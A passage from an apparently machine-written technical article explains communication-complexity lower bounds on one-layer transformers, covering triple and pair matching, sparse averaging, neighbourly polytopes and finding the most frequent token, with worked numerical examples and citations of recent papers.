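No other pair cancels if M is at least n + 1. Numbers for two different items do not add up to a multiple of M. A 1 could cancel only a −1, and Bob's numbers are all −2 or lower. Two of Alice's numbers add up to at least 2 and at most n, which is less than M, so they cannot cancel. Two of Bob's numbers cannot cancel for the same reason. So the correct answer at the first position is "yes" exactly when the subsets share an item.

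With three items, n = 7 and M = 8. If Alice holds items 1 and 3 and Bob holds items 2 and 3, the input is

0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 5, 4.

Alice's 4 and Bob's 4 add up to 8, which is 0 modulo 8. If Bob drops item 3, his last number becomes 1 and no pair adds up to 8. Alice still has her 4, and using it twice would give a false match, which is another reason to require different positions.

Disjointness on (n − 1)/2 items costs at least (n − 1)/2 bits, so a layer that solves triple matching must satisfy

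H(d + 2)p ≥ (n − 1)/2,

if p bits are enough for each number that the players exchange. With the more generous allowance for rounding, Sanford and colleagues' theorem says that Hdp must be at least cn / log log n, where c is a positive constant and n is large enough. The proof uses only inputs of this special form, which two layers can handle with a single head each.

The theorem rules out a layer only when the input is long enough for the inequality to fail, which happens at about 25,000 tokens for the layer with 12 heads, 64 dimensions and 16 bits. A layer of GPT-3's size has a capacity of about 197,000 bits and takes 96 × 130 × 16 = 199,680 bits to simulate, so the theorem does not determine whether it can do triple matching at GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. For this layer, the inequality fails at about 400,000 tokens, or at about 1.2 million if each number takes the 48 bits of the rigorous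 rounding argument. The limit could therefore matter even for a layer of this size at a million tokens.

### Two numbers that add up to zero

The task becomes easy with pairs instead of triples. In pair matching, or Match2, the transformer must determine for each number whether it and some number in the list sum to 0 modulo M. Here Sanford and colleagues do let a number pair with itself. They solve Match2 with a single head and d = 3 for any input length, using numbers of order log M bits when M is at most polynomial in n.

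Their construction places each number x on a circle, at the angle 2πx/M. The query for a number is c(cos, sin, 1) of its angle, and the key is (cos, −sin, 0), where c is a large constant. By the formula for the cosine of a sum, the score between the numbers x and y is

c · cos(2π(x + y)/M).

The score is c if x + y is 0 modulo M, and smaller otherwise. A blank token at the end of the input has the key (0, 0, 1), so its score is c for every query. It shares the weight about equally with any matches, like the special token in Behrens and colleagues' construction. The blank has the value 0 and all other tokens have the value 1, so the head returns almost 0 if there is no match and about 1/2 or more if there is at least one. A readout with two ReLU units can separate the two cases.

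For M = 8, the closest non-match is 45 degrees off and scores 0.71c. With seven numbers, c = 13 is enough to keep the output below 1/6 when there is no match. For general M, neighbouring angles can be much closer together, so Sanford and colleagues take c = M² log(6n).

Communication complexity explains the difference between pair matching and triple matching. Suppose Alice and Bob both know x, the number at the answering position. In pair matching, each of them looks for M − x in their own half, and Alice uses one bit to tell Bob whether she found it. In triple matching, one of x's two partners may be in Alice's half and the other in Bob's. Bob then needs to know which numbers Alice holds, and she can't convey that in one bit.

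Sanford and colleagues describe attention as a pairwise operation for this reason. They show that a head modified to score triples of positions solves triple matching with d = 5, though practical transformers don't use such heads. An ordinary layer can also solve it if both partners of a number must lie within K positions of it. The layer can copy that whole neighbourhood to one position, with d of order K log n, and the readout can then search it for the partners.

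### Other tasks

Whether the argument works can depend on how the positions are split. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that the simulation works for any division of the positions, with 3Hd(p + log₂ n) bits of communication. The paper applies this result to strings of round and square brackets nested at most two deep, where the task is to decide whether every bracket closes correctly.

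If Alice holds the first half of such a string, she only has to tell Bob which brackets are still open. There are seven possibilities, and an eighth if her half already contains a mistake, so three bits are enough. But if Alice holds the odd positions and Bob the even ones, Bhattamishra and colleagues show that they must exchange at least n − 1 bits. One attention layer therefore needs Hd to be at least (n − 1)/(3(p + log₂ n)). A recurrent network needs only a constant size, because it reads the string from left to right and its memory only has to hold the same three bits that Alice sends.

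The single message in the 2024 version of the protocol matters for the task in that paper's title. An induction head looks for the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that came next. To prove a limit, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky start from the problem in which Alice holds k bits and Bob wants to know one of them. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the input is

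0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

Alice's bits are in the second, fourth and sixth positions. Bob writes a question mark in front of the bit he wants and zeros in front of the others, and both know the final question mark. The previous question mark is followed by a 0, which is the bit Bob wants. This problem requires a lot of communication only if Bob can't send messages, so a simulation with messages in both directions would prove almost nothing. With a single message from Alice to Bob, Sanford and colleagues get Hdp ≥ cn for an alphabet of three symbols, whereas two layers need only a capacity of order log n.

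Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, prove a limit for a statistical relative of this task. Their conditional 3-gram is an estimate of the next symbol from earlier parts of the input. In the proof, the transformer must find the earlier places where the last two symbols occurred and say how often a particular third symbol followed. Alice and Bob write their bits in alternation, with a 2 before each pair, and end the input with 2 1. If Alice holds items 1 and 3 and Bob holds items 2 and 3, the input is

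2 1 0 2 0 1 2 1 1 2 1.

Before the end of the sequence, the pair 2 1 occurs once for each of Alice's items, and a 1 follows it exactly when Bob also holds that item. The share of these pairs followed by a 1 is therefore the fraction of Alice's items that Bob also holds, which is one half in this example and 0 only if the sets are disjoint. To tell 0 from the smallest positive share, the transformer needs an error of at most about 1/(3n).

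In this proof Alice adds up the heads before she sends her vector, so the limit is

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ n/3,

where d is the length of the layer's combined output. At 16 bits, a million tokens require 2H + d to be at least 20,800 or so. GPT-3's layers have 2 × 96 + 12,288 = 12,480.

*Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends triple matching to k numbers that add up to 0. It reduces from a version of disjointness with k − 1 players and obtains a limit of order n / log log n for each fixed k. The constant shrinks exponentially as k grows, and the paper leaves open whether this loss is necessary.

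Two players are enough for larger k too, if the modulus can be large enough and the k positions must be different. For k = 4, one extra position holds a 0, and the answering position holds −5L for some large number L. Alice adds L to each of her numbers from the triple-matching proof, and Bob adds 4L to each of his. Three other numbers can cancel the −5L only if they are one of Alice's, one of Bob's and the extra 0, and the small parts cancel only if the players share an item. For larger k the same argument works with k − 3 zeros and the multiples L, kL and −(k + 1)L. A modulus of order k³n leaves enough room. The players can then encode about (n − k)/2 items, so the constant doesn't depend on k as long as k is at most, say, half of n.

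*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He et al., 2026) uses a similar argument to compare full attention with sparse attention, which saves computation by looking at only part of the input. The paper's variant of sparse attention divides the input into blocks of B tokens, compresses each block into one vector, and reads a few selected blocks in full. In the communication model, each block is a player who sends Hdp bits to the player with the last token. That player can then read the selected blocks.

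For pair matching with earlier tokens, they conclude that Hdp must be of order B log n, although full attention needs only one head, with d = 3 and p = log n. This can hold only for blocks much shorter than the input. Their modulus M is of order n, so M bits are enough to record which values appear in any block. If a block is a tenth of the input, B log n exceeds M for large enough n. For blocks of 512 tokens in an input of a million, B log₂ n is about 10,000 bits, a twentieth of the capacity of a GPT-3 layer.

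### Hard inputs and typical inputs

These proofs all concern the worst case. By itself, the deterministic bound for disjointness shows only that a layer that is too small makes at least one mistake. That would be a weak result if the layer failed on only one input among billions.

The lower bound holds for randomised protocols that may be wrong a third of the time. By a minimax argument that Yao introduced in the 1970s, there is therefore a fixed probability distribution over inputs on which every deterministic protocol with too few bits is wrong at least a third of the time. A layer whose capacity is too small by a constant factor fails on a large share of inputs from that distribution, and a layer that small also fails at triple matching on a large share of the inputs that encode them.

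But these inputs are carefully chosen, and simple random ones can be easy. If Alice and Bob each include every one of 20 items with probability one half, their subsets are disjoint with probability (3/4)²⁰, about 0.3 per cent. A layer that always answers "not disjoint" is then right 99.7 per cent of the time. Random inputs can also make triple matching easy. If M = n + 1 and all the numbers are random, a long list almost certainly contains a match for any given number, and if M is as large as n⁴ it almost certainly contains none. A small layer can therefore score nearly perfectly on either kind of list without solving the task.

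Trained models can also fail at lengths where the theorems don't rule out success. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of width 256 on the bracket task. These were almost perfect up to length 100 but struggled with longer strings, while two-layer transformers of width 64 were almost perfect up to length 400. With 32-bit numbers, the formula requires Hd to be only 4 at length 400, so the one-layer failure must have a cause other than the limit, such as training.

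Xu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 12-bit inputs to compute the parity of a few hidden bits. Its accuracy was 100 per cent for two bits, 71 per cent for three and 51 per cent for six, which is no better than guessing. They state that their theorem does not apply at n = 12, and they attribute part of the failure to trained transformers' tendency to learn simpler functions.

### The largest limit the method can give

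Alice can always send Bob her entire half of the input, which takes (n/2) log₂ V bits. For a million tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 8 million bits. So no two-player argument can show that a layer needs much more capacity than this, even if no computer could evaluate the function.

Better proofs cannot raise this ceiling in this model, because a single head with equal weights and d = n can deliver the whole input to one position. Token j writes its number into coordinate j and zeros everywhere else, and the readout multiplies the average by n. An unrestricted readout can then compute any function of the input. Proving size limits beyond this point would require restricting what the readout can do.

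The method gives almost no limit for parity and other tasks that Alice and Bob can solve by exchanging few bits. A proof that parity needs many heads has to use the fact that a head computes a weighted average. The simulation never uses this fact, and would work just as well if the heads combined their numbers in any other way that let each player summarise their own half. The argument also depends on p being finite, since with exact arithmetic a single number could encode Alice's whole half.

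## Averaging over a chosen subset of the input

A head with equal weights averages all n tokens. If the answer is the average of only q of them, the resources the layer needs depend on whether those q positions are fixed for all inputs or specified in each input.

If the subset is the same for every input, a head can average over it using no more dimensions than the values themselves have. Suppose the subset is always positions 2, 5 and 7. The input function receives each token's position, so it can multiply the values at these three positions by n/3 and replace all other values with 0. Equal weights then give exactly the average of the three values.

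In sparse averaging, which Sanford and colleagues introduced, each token carries its position, a value vector of d′ numbers with length at most 1, and a list of q positions. At each token, the layer must output the average of the values at the listed positions, with an error of at most ε on every input. If six tokens have the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and one of them lists positions 1, 4 and 6, its output should be 2/3. The input function can't remove the irrelevant values in advance, because it processes each token without access to the other tokens' lists. The attention weights therefore have to select the listed values, which requires enough dimensions.

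### A query for every list

The head should give each listed position a weight of about 1/q and every other position a weight close to 0. This is simple with n dimensions. The key of position j has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, and the query is the sum of the listed keys, so listed positions score 1 and all others score 0.

Sanford and colleagues use random keys to get by with far fewer dimensions. The key uⱼ of position j is a random vector like those that represent letters in CountAttend, with k entries of +1/√k or −1/√k, where k is of order q log n. By a 2005 theorem of Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao, the keys can be chosen so that every list of q positions has a query w with

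w·uⱼ = 1 if position j is on the list, and |w·uⱼ| ≤ 1/2 if it is not.

The theorem comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few non-zero entries from few measurements. The construction of w starts with the linear combination of the listed keys whose inner product with each of them is exactly 1, found by solving q linear equations. Its inner product with an unlisted key is a sum of q small terms with random signs, usually about √(q/k) in size. For some lists, a few unlisted keys correlate with many of the listed ones, and their inner products with the combination exceed 1/2. Candès and Tao subtract a correction vector that has the same inner products with those few keys and inner product 0 with the listed ones. This causes smaller errors, which they correct in the same way, and the corrections shrink fast enough that their sum converges.

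The factor q log n appears because one set of keys has to work for every list. There are at most n^q lists, and the chance that random keys fail for a particular list falls exponentially with k.

As in CountAttend, the construction multiplies the scores by a large factor, here 2 log(4n/ε). Each listed position then weighs at least 4n/ε times as much as any unlisted one. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 21.2 and the ratio is 40,000, so all the unlisted positions together weigh at most a fortieth as much as one listed position. With four listed positions, less than 1 per cent of the weight falls on unlisted ones. This error is smaller than the target allows, which leaves room for rounding, for which p of order log((q/ε) log n) bits is enough. The values take another d′ dimensions, so the head needs d of order d′ + q log n.

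The readout can return the head's output unchanged, because that output is already the answer. The input function must turn a list into its query, which is the hard part. Sanford and colleagues let it look the query up in a table, which would have about 41 billion entries for lists of four positions out of 1,000. A real network would have to compute the query instead, by solving the equations at least approximately.

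The same head can also output the listed values separately. If each value occupies its own coordinate, with zeros in the others, averaging does not mix them. This is how a single layer copies a whole neighbourhood to one position in the local version of triple matching.

### Lists as faces of a polytope

A query ranks the keys by how far they extend in its direction. For the q listed positions to share the top score, their keys must lie in one hyperplane perpendicular to the query, with all the other keys on the same side of it. The listed keys then form a face of the polytope whose corners are the n keys. A head that can average any q positions in this way therefore needs a polytope in which every q corners form a face, which is called a q-neighbourly polytope.

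Two dimensions are enough for q = 1, since each corner of a convex polygon is the farthest point in some direction, but not for q = 2. The diagonals of a square cross at its centre, so both pairs of opposite corners have the same average score. If both corners of one pair score 1, at least one corner of the other pair scores 1 or more, so no query can select the first pair alone.

Radon's theorem extends this to higher dimensions. Any D + 2 points in D dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. Where the hulls meet, a weighted average of one group's scores equals a weighted average of the other's, so no query can score every point in one group above every point in the other. With D = 2q − 1 there are 2q + 1 points, so the smaller group has at most q. If n is at least 3q, we can add positions from outside both groups until the smaller group has exactly q. No query can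 select these q positions, so the keys need at least 2q dimensions.

When a head fails like this, some unlisted position gets at least as much weight as some listed one. The correct weights are 0 and 1/q, so at least one of the two is off by 1/(2q) or more. If the head passes the values through unchanged, its output is off by the same amount on an input with the value 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. GPT-3's heads have d = 128, so one of them can't select more than 64 arbitrary positions in this way, however precise its numbers are.

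Exactly 2q dimensions are also enough. Let the key of position j be (j, j², …, j²ᵠ). The product of (j − s)² over all listed positions s is a polynomial in j that is 0 at the listed positions and at least 1 at every other whole number, so its negative is a suitable score. The coefficients of this negated polynomial are the entries of the query, and the constant term can be dropped because it changes every score equally.

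For the list 2, 5, the query is (140, −69, 14, −1), and positions 1 to 6 score 84, 100, 96, 96, 100 and 84. Positions 2 and 5 score at least 4 higher than the others, so multiplying the scores by a large enough constant gives them nearly all of the weight.

The polytope with these corners is called cyclic. Sanford and colleagues use it to show that, with exact arithmetic, d of order d′ + q is enough for any n. They also prove that d must be at least about q, by counting how many groups of keys a plane can cut off. This lower bound, like the bound of 2q above, assumes that the keys depend only on position and that the values pass through unchanged. Without the second assumption no such bound can hold, because a single exact number can encode the whole input for the readout.

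The threshold of 2q holds for any softmax, not just the one in attention. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves it for the output layer of a language model, where the context vector replaces the query and the vectors for the possible next words replace the keys. The layer can spread its probability evenly over any q words exactly when it has at least 2q dimensions, provided the vocabulary has at least 2q + 2 words and more words than dimensions.

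### What the factor of log n pays for

The cyclic keys have fewer dimensions than random keys but need many more bits. For n = 1,000 and q = 3, the largest entry is 1,000⁶, which takes 60 bits. In general, a cyclic key has 2q entries of up to about 2q log₂ n bits each, so it can take on the order of q² log n bits. A random key has about q log n entries of a few bits each.

Document retrieval poses the same geometrical problem, because a search engine that represents queries and documents as vectors must score the relevant documents above all others. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) scale all vectors to length 1 and study the margin, which is the distance of the scores from the threshold that separates relevant from irrelevant documents. If any q of n documents may be relevant, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√q), and getting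 within a constant factor of that takes on the order of q log(n/q) dimensions. With 2q + 1 dimensions a positive margin is always possible, but they guarantee only (2n)^(−2q)·(2q)^(−1/4), which is less than 10⁻⁶⁶ for 10 relevant documents out of 1,000.

Their lower bound describes the trade-off between the two extremes. For n at least 3q, any arrangement with margin m satisfies

d · log(1 + 2/(m√q)) ≥ C q log(n/q)

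for some constant C. The logarithm on the left is roughly the number of digits needed to resolve the margin, and the right-hand side is of the same order as the number of bits it takes to name q positions out of n. A head whose keys depend only on position therefore has to pay for the list either in dimensions or in precision.

According to *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), the polynomial construction is not feasible in practice because it generally needs infinite precision. For any given n and q, however, the whole-number keys above have a finite number of digits. As n and q grow, the keys soon need more than the 16 or 32 bits of ordinary hardware.

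### The lower bound from communication

Sanford and colleagues prove that there is a constant c such that, if dp is at most cq, no limited-precision transformer with one layer and a single head can do sparse averaging with an error of 1/(2q), whatever keys, values and readout it uses. This holds for large enough q and any n of at least 2q + 1. The proof reduces set disjointness to sparse averaging. Alice and Bob each have a subset of q items. Alice holds the answering token and its list, and Bob holds the values.

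Item i corresponds to the two positions 2i − 1 and 2i. Let aᵢ be 1 if Alice holds item i and 0 otherwise, and let bᵢ be the same for Bob. Alice lists position 2i − aᵢ, which is the odd position of the pair if she holds the item and the even one if she doesn't. Bob sets the value at the odd position to 2bᵢ − 1, which is 1 if he holds the item and −1 if he doesn't. The value at the even position is always −1. A listed position therefore has the value 1 only if both players hold the item.

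Take q = 4, a = 1010 and b = 0110, so that Alice holds items 1 and 3 and Bob holds items 2 and 3. The values at positions 1 to 8 are

−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1.

Alice lists positions 1, 4, 5 and 8, where the values are −1, −1, 1 and −1, so their average is −1/2. If Bob removes item 3 from his subset, the value at position 5 becomes −1 and the average becomes −1. In general, the average is exactly −1 if the subsets are disjoint and at least −1 + 2/q otherwise, so Bob can determine which case holds from any output within 1/(2q) of the average.

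The paper gives Alice's positions as 2i + aᵢ − 1. With this formula she picks the odd position when she does not hold item i, so she tests the complement of her subset. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, because Alice can flip her bits before she starts.

Alice's message in this split takes on the order of dp bits. Disjointness on q items requires at least q bits, so dp must be at least of order q. With H heads, the same argument shows that Hdp must be at least of order q.

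A fooling set chosen for this task gives a stronger bound. Let Alice's list be any q of the first n − 1 positions, and let Bob put −1 at the positions on her list and 1 at all others. The average is −1 in every one of these inputs. If Alice's list comes from one of them and Bob's values come from another, at least one listed position has the value 1, so the average is higher. Each list therefore needs a different transcript, and the players must exchange at least

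log₂ C(n − 1, q) ≥ q log₂((n − 1)/q)

bits, where C(n − 1, q) is the number of possible lists. For q = 4 and n = 1,001 that is 36 bits instead of 4.

Sanford and colleagues describe the construction as optimal up to factors logarithmic in q and doubly logarithmic in n. The lower bound of order q log(n/q) justifies this, at least when q is much smaller than n and the values have few dimensions. Their lower bound of order q doesn't, because the construction uses q log n dimensions, a factor of log n more.

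### Fully connected and recurrent networks

Sanford and colleagues designed sparse averaging to show what attention is good at and to measure how the power of a head grows with d. They compare the head with two older kinds of network that need far more resources for this task. The comparison comes out differently on other tasks, such as checking nested brackets, which a recurrent network of constant size can do but a small attention layer can't.

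A fully connected network takes the whole input as one long vector and multiplies it by a weight matrix. The later layers depend on the input only through this product, whose length is the width of the first layer. For q up to n/2, a network with an error of 1/(2q) needs a first layer at least nd′/2 wide, even if the rest of the network can compute any function. For n = 2,048 tokens with values of dimension d′ = 128, that is 131,072 units.

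The proof finds a change in the values that leaves the first layer's output the same. For example, with two tokens, one-number values and a first layer of width 1, the layer could compute the sum of the values. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give 0, so the network must give the same answer for both. If the list contains only position 1, the correct answers are 1 and −1, so the network is off by at least 1 on one of them.

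In the general case, the proof sets the first q − 1 values to 0. If the first layer is narrower than nd′/2, it has fewer outputs than there are numbers in the remaining values. Some non-zero choice of these values therefore gives the same layer output as its negative. The choice can be scaled so that its longest vector has length 1. When the network is asked to average that vector with the q − 1 zeros, the correct answers for the choice and its negative are 2/q apart. The network gives the same output for both, so it is off by at least 1/q on one of them.

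This argument gives a bound in numbers, while the bound for attention is in bits. It relies on the values being arbitrary real numbers, because if each value were a single bit, a first layer of width 1 could pack all n of them into one long number.

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the worst case with an average over random inputs. The values are Gaussian, each input has one random list, and any network with fewer than nd′ units in its first layer has an expected squared error of at least (n − q)/(nq(n − 1)). For n = 200 and q = 3 this is only 0.0017, while a network that always outputs 0 has an error of d′/3, so the bound allows a network slightly narrower than nd′ to be almost perfect. But each further missing unit raises the bound by the same amount, so a network of half the required width has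 at least about half the error of one that always outputs 0.

Sanford and colleagues show that a recurrent network needs at least (n − 1)/2 bits of memory, even when q = 1 and each value is a single number. The difficulty arises when the values come before the lists. Alice writes one token for each item, with the value −1 if she holds the item and 1 if she doesn't. She adds one more token with the value 1, runs the network on these tokens and sends Bob its memory. Bob continues the run with one token for each item, which lists the position of Alice's token for that item if he holds it and the position of her extra token if he doesn't. They share an item exactly when at least one of Bob's outputs is below 0, so the memory must have at least as many bits as disjointness requires.

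In Hsu's talk on these results, Sanford and colleagues start from the problem in which Bob wants one of Alice's bits and only she may speak, as in the proof for induction heads. With one-bit values at the first n − 1 positions and a list at the last, the network then needs n − 1 bits of memory. Unlike this proof, the proof with disjointness also covers networks that read the input several times. With two passes, the players send the memory three times in all, so it must still hold at least (n − 1)/6 bits.

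If a recurrent network receives the list first, it only has to store the list, which takes on the order of q log n bits, and a running sum. A transformer avoids the problem because it keeps the keys and values of all n tokens until the query arrives. The head uses few dimensions per position, but the layer's total storage still grows with n.

### Learning to select

The 2023 paper also reports a small experiment with n = 20, q = 3 and 1,000 training examples. Each token contained a random value vector of four numbers, a random code of seven numbers for its position, and the codes of the three listed positions. Sanford and colleagues trained a single attention head of width 100, a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and an LSTM (a common recurrent network) with two layers and a hidden state of 800 numbers. Only the attention head generalised well to new examples. After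 40,000 training steps, its attention weights were concentrated on the listed positions, much as in the construction.

The size limits do not explain the other two failures, because at this scale the theorems require only 40 units in the first layer and 10 bits of memory, and both networks had far more. Sanford and colleagues describe the LSTM as standard, so it probably read only from left to right, which would have kept it from using listed values that came later in the input. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily attention learns the task than of how large the other networks must be.

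Wang and colleagues later proved that gradient descent can find the solution. They train one attention layer, with width of order d′ + q log n, starting from zero weights. Its error goes to 0 when q is constant and training uses the exact average loss over all inputs instead of a finite sample. The weights converge to values that make each position's score proportional to the inner product of the position's code and the list's code.

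Their setting makes the problem easier because the input already contains the list's code, computed from the position codes by the same linear equations used in the first step of constructing w. Gradient descent only has to learn to compare the codes and copy the values.

In the proof, the network also draws new random position codes throughout training, which helps with longer inputs. Wang and colleagues trained on inputs of 200 tokens with q = 3 and tested on 250, 300, 350 and 400. The error on the longer inputs fell towards 0 within about 10,000 steps with fresh random codes, but stayed above a positive constant with one fixed set. The codes had 170 dimensions, not many fewer than the 200 needed for one coordinate per position. Random codes reduce the dimension substantially only for much longer inputs.

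Attention can also learn from fewer examples. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general task in which the output is some function of the q listed tokens, not necessarily their average. A one-layer transformer with q heads can learn it from a number of examples that grows only like a power of log n. Fully connected networks of any width need at least nd′ examples, even for q = 1. This is because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, leaves the first-layer weights in the space spanned by the training inputs, so the network ignores directions outside that space. Recurrent networks need a number of examples that grows like a power of n. But if all tokens carry the same list, a power of log n is enough for them too, because the first token already determines which values to keep.

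Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also prove that a transformer with fewer heads can fail, even with unlimited data. For example, computing the sum of the squared lengths of the q listed vectors requires at least qd′/(q + d′) heads, which is close to q when d′ is large. This limit arises because their transformer has no input function, so attention averages the vectors before anything can square them. An input function can compute each vector's squared length first, and a single head can then average the results.

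A small dimension may be sufficient but hard to use in training. Bangachev and colleagues trained vectors directly to separate every pair of documents from all others. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each score separately, training reached a positive margin with close to five dimensions, the minimum, almost regardless of the number of documents. With InfoNCE, a loss based on a softmax over the documents, the required dimension grew with the number of documents.

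Fixed subsets are easy to compute but can still be hard to learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to output 16 bits, each the parity of three bits of a 16-bit input. Each output depended on the same three positions for every input. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped abruptly each time the model learned which three positions mattered for one of the outputs. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 input bits and medium-sized subsets, the model did not learn the task at all. On this kind of task, an MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the correct positions about ten times as efficiently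 as the transformer.

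## Finding the most frequent token

The most frequent element task doesn't specify which letter to count, so a player who sees only half of the input can't tell which one matters. Suppose Alice holds b b b a a and Bob holds c c c a a. The most common letter is b in Alice's half and c in Bob's, but the answer is 4, the number of a's. If Alice sent only her most common letter and its count, Bob would answer 3. She has to send something about every letter she holds, which is more information than a small attention layer can carry.

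### Writing two sets as a list of tokens

Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can find the most frequent token only if its capacity Hdp is at least a constant times the smaller of V and n, whatever function its readout computes.

The proof encodes set disjointness. Each item i has three tokens of its own, sᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ. Alice writes sᵢ if she holds the item and yᵢ if she doesn't, and Bob writes sᵢ if he holds it and zᵢ if he doesn't. With three items, Alice's bits 101 and Bob's bits 011 give the input

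s₁ y₂ s₃ z₁ s₂ s₃.

Both players hold item 3, so s₃ occurs twice. If Bob didn't hold item 3, his last token would be z₃, all six tokens would be different, and the top count would be 1. In general, only the s tokens can appear in both halves, so the top count is 2 if the sets share an item and 1 if they don't.

The input ends with a token that both players know, and the readout sits there. Alice and Bob can therefore simulate the layer with the two-way protocol at a cost of H(d + 2)p bits. With k items, the input has 2k + 1 positions and uses 3k + 1 different tokens, so

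H(d + 2)p ≥ k

for every k with 2k + 1 ≤ n and 3k + 1 ≤ V.

When the vocabulary is too small for the input length, Yehudai and colleagues shorten the input to fit it. This leaves a small gap in the proof, because a layer designed for n tokens doesn't have to work on shorter inputs. Repeating every token r times and adding a few filler tokens to reach length n fixes this, since the top count is then 2r or r.

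*The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (Alon, Matias and Szegedy, 1996) had already used this repetition, and an earlier form of the reduction, for programs that read a long list once with little memory. Alice runs the program on her items and sends Bob the contents of its memory, and he continues the run on his items. The program therefore needs memory proportional to V. The proof uses the randomised lower bound for disjointness, so it also covers programs that sometimes err. It covers approximate answers too, because an estimate that is off by less than a third of the true count is below 4/3 when the count is 1 and above 4/3 when it is 2. The same holds for an attention layer, so allowing it an error of this size gains at most a constant factor.

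Alon and colleagues go further and rule out estimates within a factor of 100. They use many players, whose sets are either disjoint or share a single item, so the top count is either 1 or the number of players. Many players can also simulate an attention layer, because each can add their own part of every sum.

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) states the reduction as a general lemma for any task that can encode set disjointness. It applies the lemma to graph problems whose input is a list of nodes and edges. If numbers have on the order of log n bits, a single layer then needs Hd of order at least n/log n.

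### A threshold in bits

Computing the histogram gives an upper bound on the resources needed to find the most frequent token. With d = V, one head and about log₂ n bits of precision, a layer can bring all V counts to the last position, and the readout only has to return the token with the largest count.

Finding the maximum of V numbers takes more computation than selecting one of them. Yehudai and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer and on the order of V² units, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 tokens. A deeper network can instead compare the counts in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one is left. The larger of two counts x and y is y + ReLU(x − y), which takes two hidden units, one of them to pass y along. For 50,000 tokens, this requires 16 rounds and about 100,000 units in total. Two layers of attention can avoid the large readout.

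The histogram's capacity is about V log₂ n bits, but the theorem requires only on the order of V bits when the input is long. Most of this gap comes from the proof, because disjointness uses only two possible counts per item. A fooling set designed for this task gives a stronger bound.

Consider inputs in which each of V letters occurs exactly C = n/V times, so the top count is C. Alice's half may contain from 0 to C copies of each letter, as long as she has n/2 tokens in all, and Bob's half contains the rest. For example, with four letters and C = 2, Alice could hold a a b b and Bob c c d d, or Alice could hold a a b c and Bob b c d d. Combining Alice's half of the first input with Bob's half of the second gives three b's, so the top count is 3.

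The same happens with any two such inputs. Alice's two possible halves are different but equally long, so at least one letter is more common in the first half than in the second. Combining the first half with the tokens that Bob holds alongside the second gives more than C copies of that letter. Every possible half for Alice therefore needs its own transcript. There are (C + 1)ᵛ ways to choose V numbers between 0 and C, writing v for V in the exponent. Their sum can take n + 1 values, and n/2 is the most common of these. So at least (C + 1)ᵛ/(n + 1) halves are possible, and the players must exchange at least

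V log₂(n/V + 1) − log₂(n + 1)

bits. If n is at least V², this is about half of what the histogram uses, or more. If V is larger than n, the players can use just n of the letters, once each, which gives nearly n bits. Unlike the bound from disjointness, this one applies only to layers that are always right.

The difference matters for layers of a realistic size. With 50,000 letters and 750,000 tokens, each letter occurs 15 times and contributes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the players need at least 199,980 bits. Simulating a layer of GPT-3's size takes only 199,680, so such a layer must get the top count wrong on some input of this length. The encoding of disjointness gives a lower bound of only 16,666 bits, which is too low to prove this. The calculation assumes, as Yehudai and colleagues do, that p bits are enough for every number in the layer, including the sums. If the players instead used 48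 bits for each number they exchange, which the rigorous rounding argument allows, the proof would need inputs of about 200 million tokens.

The theorem implies that d must grow in proportion to V if the number of heads and the precision stay fixed and the input is long enough. This is weaker than the claim by Yehudai and colleagues that a phase transition at d = V separates transformers that can count from those that can't. Nothing special happens at d = V, because the layer can trade dimensions for precision. For example, packing two counts into each coordinate halves d and doubles the number of digits, and an unrestricted readout can recover both counts from those digits.

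Their experiments don't show a transition at d = V for this task either. In the 2024 version of the paper, they trained small transformers with different values of d and recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. That size grew roughly in proportion to d, but it also did so for query count, which one head can solve with d of order log V. Limits of training could explain both trends. The 2026 revision reports results for models with three layers and three heads on inputs of 50 tokens. Even with V = 16 and d up to 64, these models did little better than random guessing.

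The revised version also contains a bound that doesn't involve precision. It concerns the network's Lipschitz constant K, the largest change in the output per unit change in the embeddings. Suppose that all embeddings have length at most R, and let u and v be the two tokens whose embeddings are closest together. An input of n copies of u has a top count of n. Replacing half of them with v lowers the top count to n/2 but moves the embeddings only slightly, so K must be large. By a packing argument, V vectors in d dimensions can't all be far apart, and the result is

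K ≥ √n (V^(1/d) − 1) / (2√2 R).

The bound applies to networks of any depth, but it depends on the vocabulary size only when d is very small. Two vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart, so the same pair of inputs gives K ≥ √n / (2√2 R) for any vocabulary. The packing argument gives a stronger bound only if V^(1/d) is greater than 2, which for 50,000 tokens means d below 16. The bound also isn't specific to finding the most frequent token, since the count of u falls from n to n/2 in query count too.

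### A token that fills more than half of the input

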